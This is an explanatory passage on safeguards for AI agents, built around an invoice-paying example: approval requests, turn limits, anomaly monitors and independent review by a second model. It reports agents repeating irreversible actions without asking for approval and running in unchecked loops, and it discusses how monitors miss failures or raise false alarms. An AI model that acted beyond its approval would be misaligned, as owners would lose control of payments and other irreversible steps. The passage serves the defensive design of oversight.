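When an agent asks a person for approval, the person can get tired or approve by habit. If the owner receives twelve requests in a morning and the first eleven are routine, the request for Norbury Print will probably get the same quick yes. Asking less often, and only about actions that matter, should help. For AGENTABSTAIN, Liu and colleagues labelled each of the 541 tools available to their agents by whether it looked something up, checked something or changed something. Only 176 changed anything. A harness with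 such labels could skip approval for the other tools, and could also skip it for changes that are easy to undo.

Letting the agent decide whether to check is riskier. In Li's tests, agents repeated irreversible actions without checking in 9.6% of cases and reversible ones in 6.3%. The difference could be due to chance, but the agents showed no sign of taking more care when an action was irreversible.

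The approval also has to cover the payment the agent actually makes. If the owner approves £640 to Norbury Print and the agent then writes a new tool call, it could get the amount or the account wrong. The harness can prevent this by storing the proposed payment, showing the owner its details, and sending that same payment once the owner agrees. Adding "this is £200 more than last month's bill" to the request gives the owner more to consider than a bare yes-or-no question.

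### Limits on turns

People seldom need a rule to stop them from trying the same thing two hundred times, because they get bored or tired first. An agent doesn't, so developers limit its turns, time or spending.

Hou and colleagues looked for places where such limits were missing or ineffective. They built a program that reads an agent project's code, finds paths that can lead back to another call to a model or a tool, and checks whether a limit applies to the whole path. Among 6,549 projects, it flagged 74 loops, and manual review confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects. The researchers found seven more by examining warnings from other methods, so 68 is a minimum. These are flaws in code, so the count doesn't show how often agents actually kept looping.

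Many frameworks for building agents offer a turn limit, but a common problem is that it covers the wrong loop. A cap on one agent's turns does nothing if an outer program keeps restarting that agent. In other projects, the loop ended only when the model produced a certain kind of reply. One assistant, for example, added a correction to the conversation and asked the model again whenever it returned empty text. If the model had kept returning empty text, the loop would have kept running, with a longer and more expensive context on every attempt.

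A limit that works as intended can still stop a job that is going well. If the invoice agent reads and pays each invoice in separate turns, a cap of 20 turns stops it after the tenth invoice, with two suppliers unpaid. A cap of 200 would let it finish but would also allow many wrong payments. It makes more sense to limit payments separately, at twelve, and allow plenty of turns.

Blocking repeated actions, as in the duplicate blocker tested on Qwen3-8B, has a similar drawback. Sebin and colleagues found repeated steps in over 90% of successful runs by the model Kimi-K2 on tasks such as diagnosing computer failures. After restarting a service, an engineer checks the same reading several times to see whether the service is recovering, and an agent has to do the same.

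### Alarms from outside

A monitor can also watch the run for problems. Dubey's monitor learns what healthy runs look like from features such as the text of each step, the tools used and the errors returned, and raises an alarm when a run departs from that pattern. It takes less than a millisecond per step and needs no examples of failure.

Its best-known result is that it caught 71% of failures with a 5% limit on false alarms. But that figure comes from simulated data into which Dubey had built the signs of each type of failure. On real runs by small models, the monitor caught 54% of failures and raised a false alarm on 17% of successful runs. The fixed checks for totals and missing calls caught more failures and raised fewer false alarms.

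If 50 of every 1,000 jobs fail, the monitor with the 17% false-alarm rate would catch 27 of them but also flag about 166 of the 950 good ones. Six out of seven alarms would then be false, and whoever receives them would soon learn to dismiss them. The fixed checks did much better, with no false alarms in 64 later runs, although their true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 5%.

The monitor also needs retraining for each new setting. When Dubey trained it on one model and used it on another, it did no better than guessing and flagged 75% of healthy runs. A firm that switched its invoice agent to a new model would have to collect healthy runs again before it could rely on the alarms.

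Monitors are more useful for problems that nobody can list in advance. They caught looping in between about half and all of the affected runs, depending on the setting. In one set of tests, a program stopped looping runs after 10 steps instead of 30, which limited the damage but didn't complete the task.

### A second pair of eyes

Hospitals often require two nurses to check a high-risk drug. If each nurse independently misses one error in ten, only one error in a hundred gets past both. If the second nurse accepts what the first one found, one in ten still gets through.

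The evidence suggests the second case is closer to ordinary practice. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes* cites a classic study in which double-checking reduced errors from 2.98 to 2.12 per 1,000 doses, a difference its researchers thought might not matter clinically. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* describes a systematic review that found insufficient evidence that double-checking was better than a single check. Most of the studies in that review hadn't established whether the nurses checked independently. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses* gives the same gap as a possible reason for the disappointing results.

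*Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, another review, explains that a "double check" can mean anything from two separate calculations to one nurse confirming what a colleague has just read out. Interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse hinder double-checking. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation exercise, hospital staff carried out a median of one of the seven double-check items. A second check can also weaken the first, because each person may count on the other to find the error.

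Unlike a clinician, a second model reviewing an agent's work has no other patients to care for and doesn't get interrupted. It is harder to ensure that the two models don't make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared the answers of several hundred models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

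Two models will also fail together if they are missing the same information. When the network delivered requests twice in Li's tests, eight models from five companies each had duplicates in 74% or 75% of runs. A reviewer reading the invoice agent's record would find one call and one receipt for invoice 7 and reasonably approve it. It would have to check the bank's ledger to find the second payment.

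A reviewer that works differently from the agent can add more than a reviewer that is merely newer or larger. Dubey had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge runs by other models. It caught 55% of the failures and wrongly flagged about 5% of the good runs. It caught all 21 cases where the agent had drifted from its goal, but only 18% of those where a tool had returned corrupted information. The statistical monitor caught every corrupted-information case in the same set of runs, so using both would cover more than either alone.

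The check is probably less independent if the reviewer sees the agent's conclusion, since *Pigeonholing* found models copying answers. A nurse may likewise be swayed by hearing a colleague's dose first. For the invoice job, it would be better to give the second model the folder, the owner's rules and the bank's ledger, but not the agent's closing message. The second model would make its own list of what the firm has paid and what is still outstanding, and an ordinary program would compare that list with the agent's.
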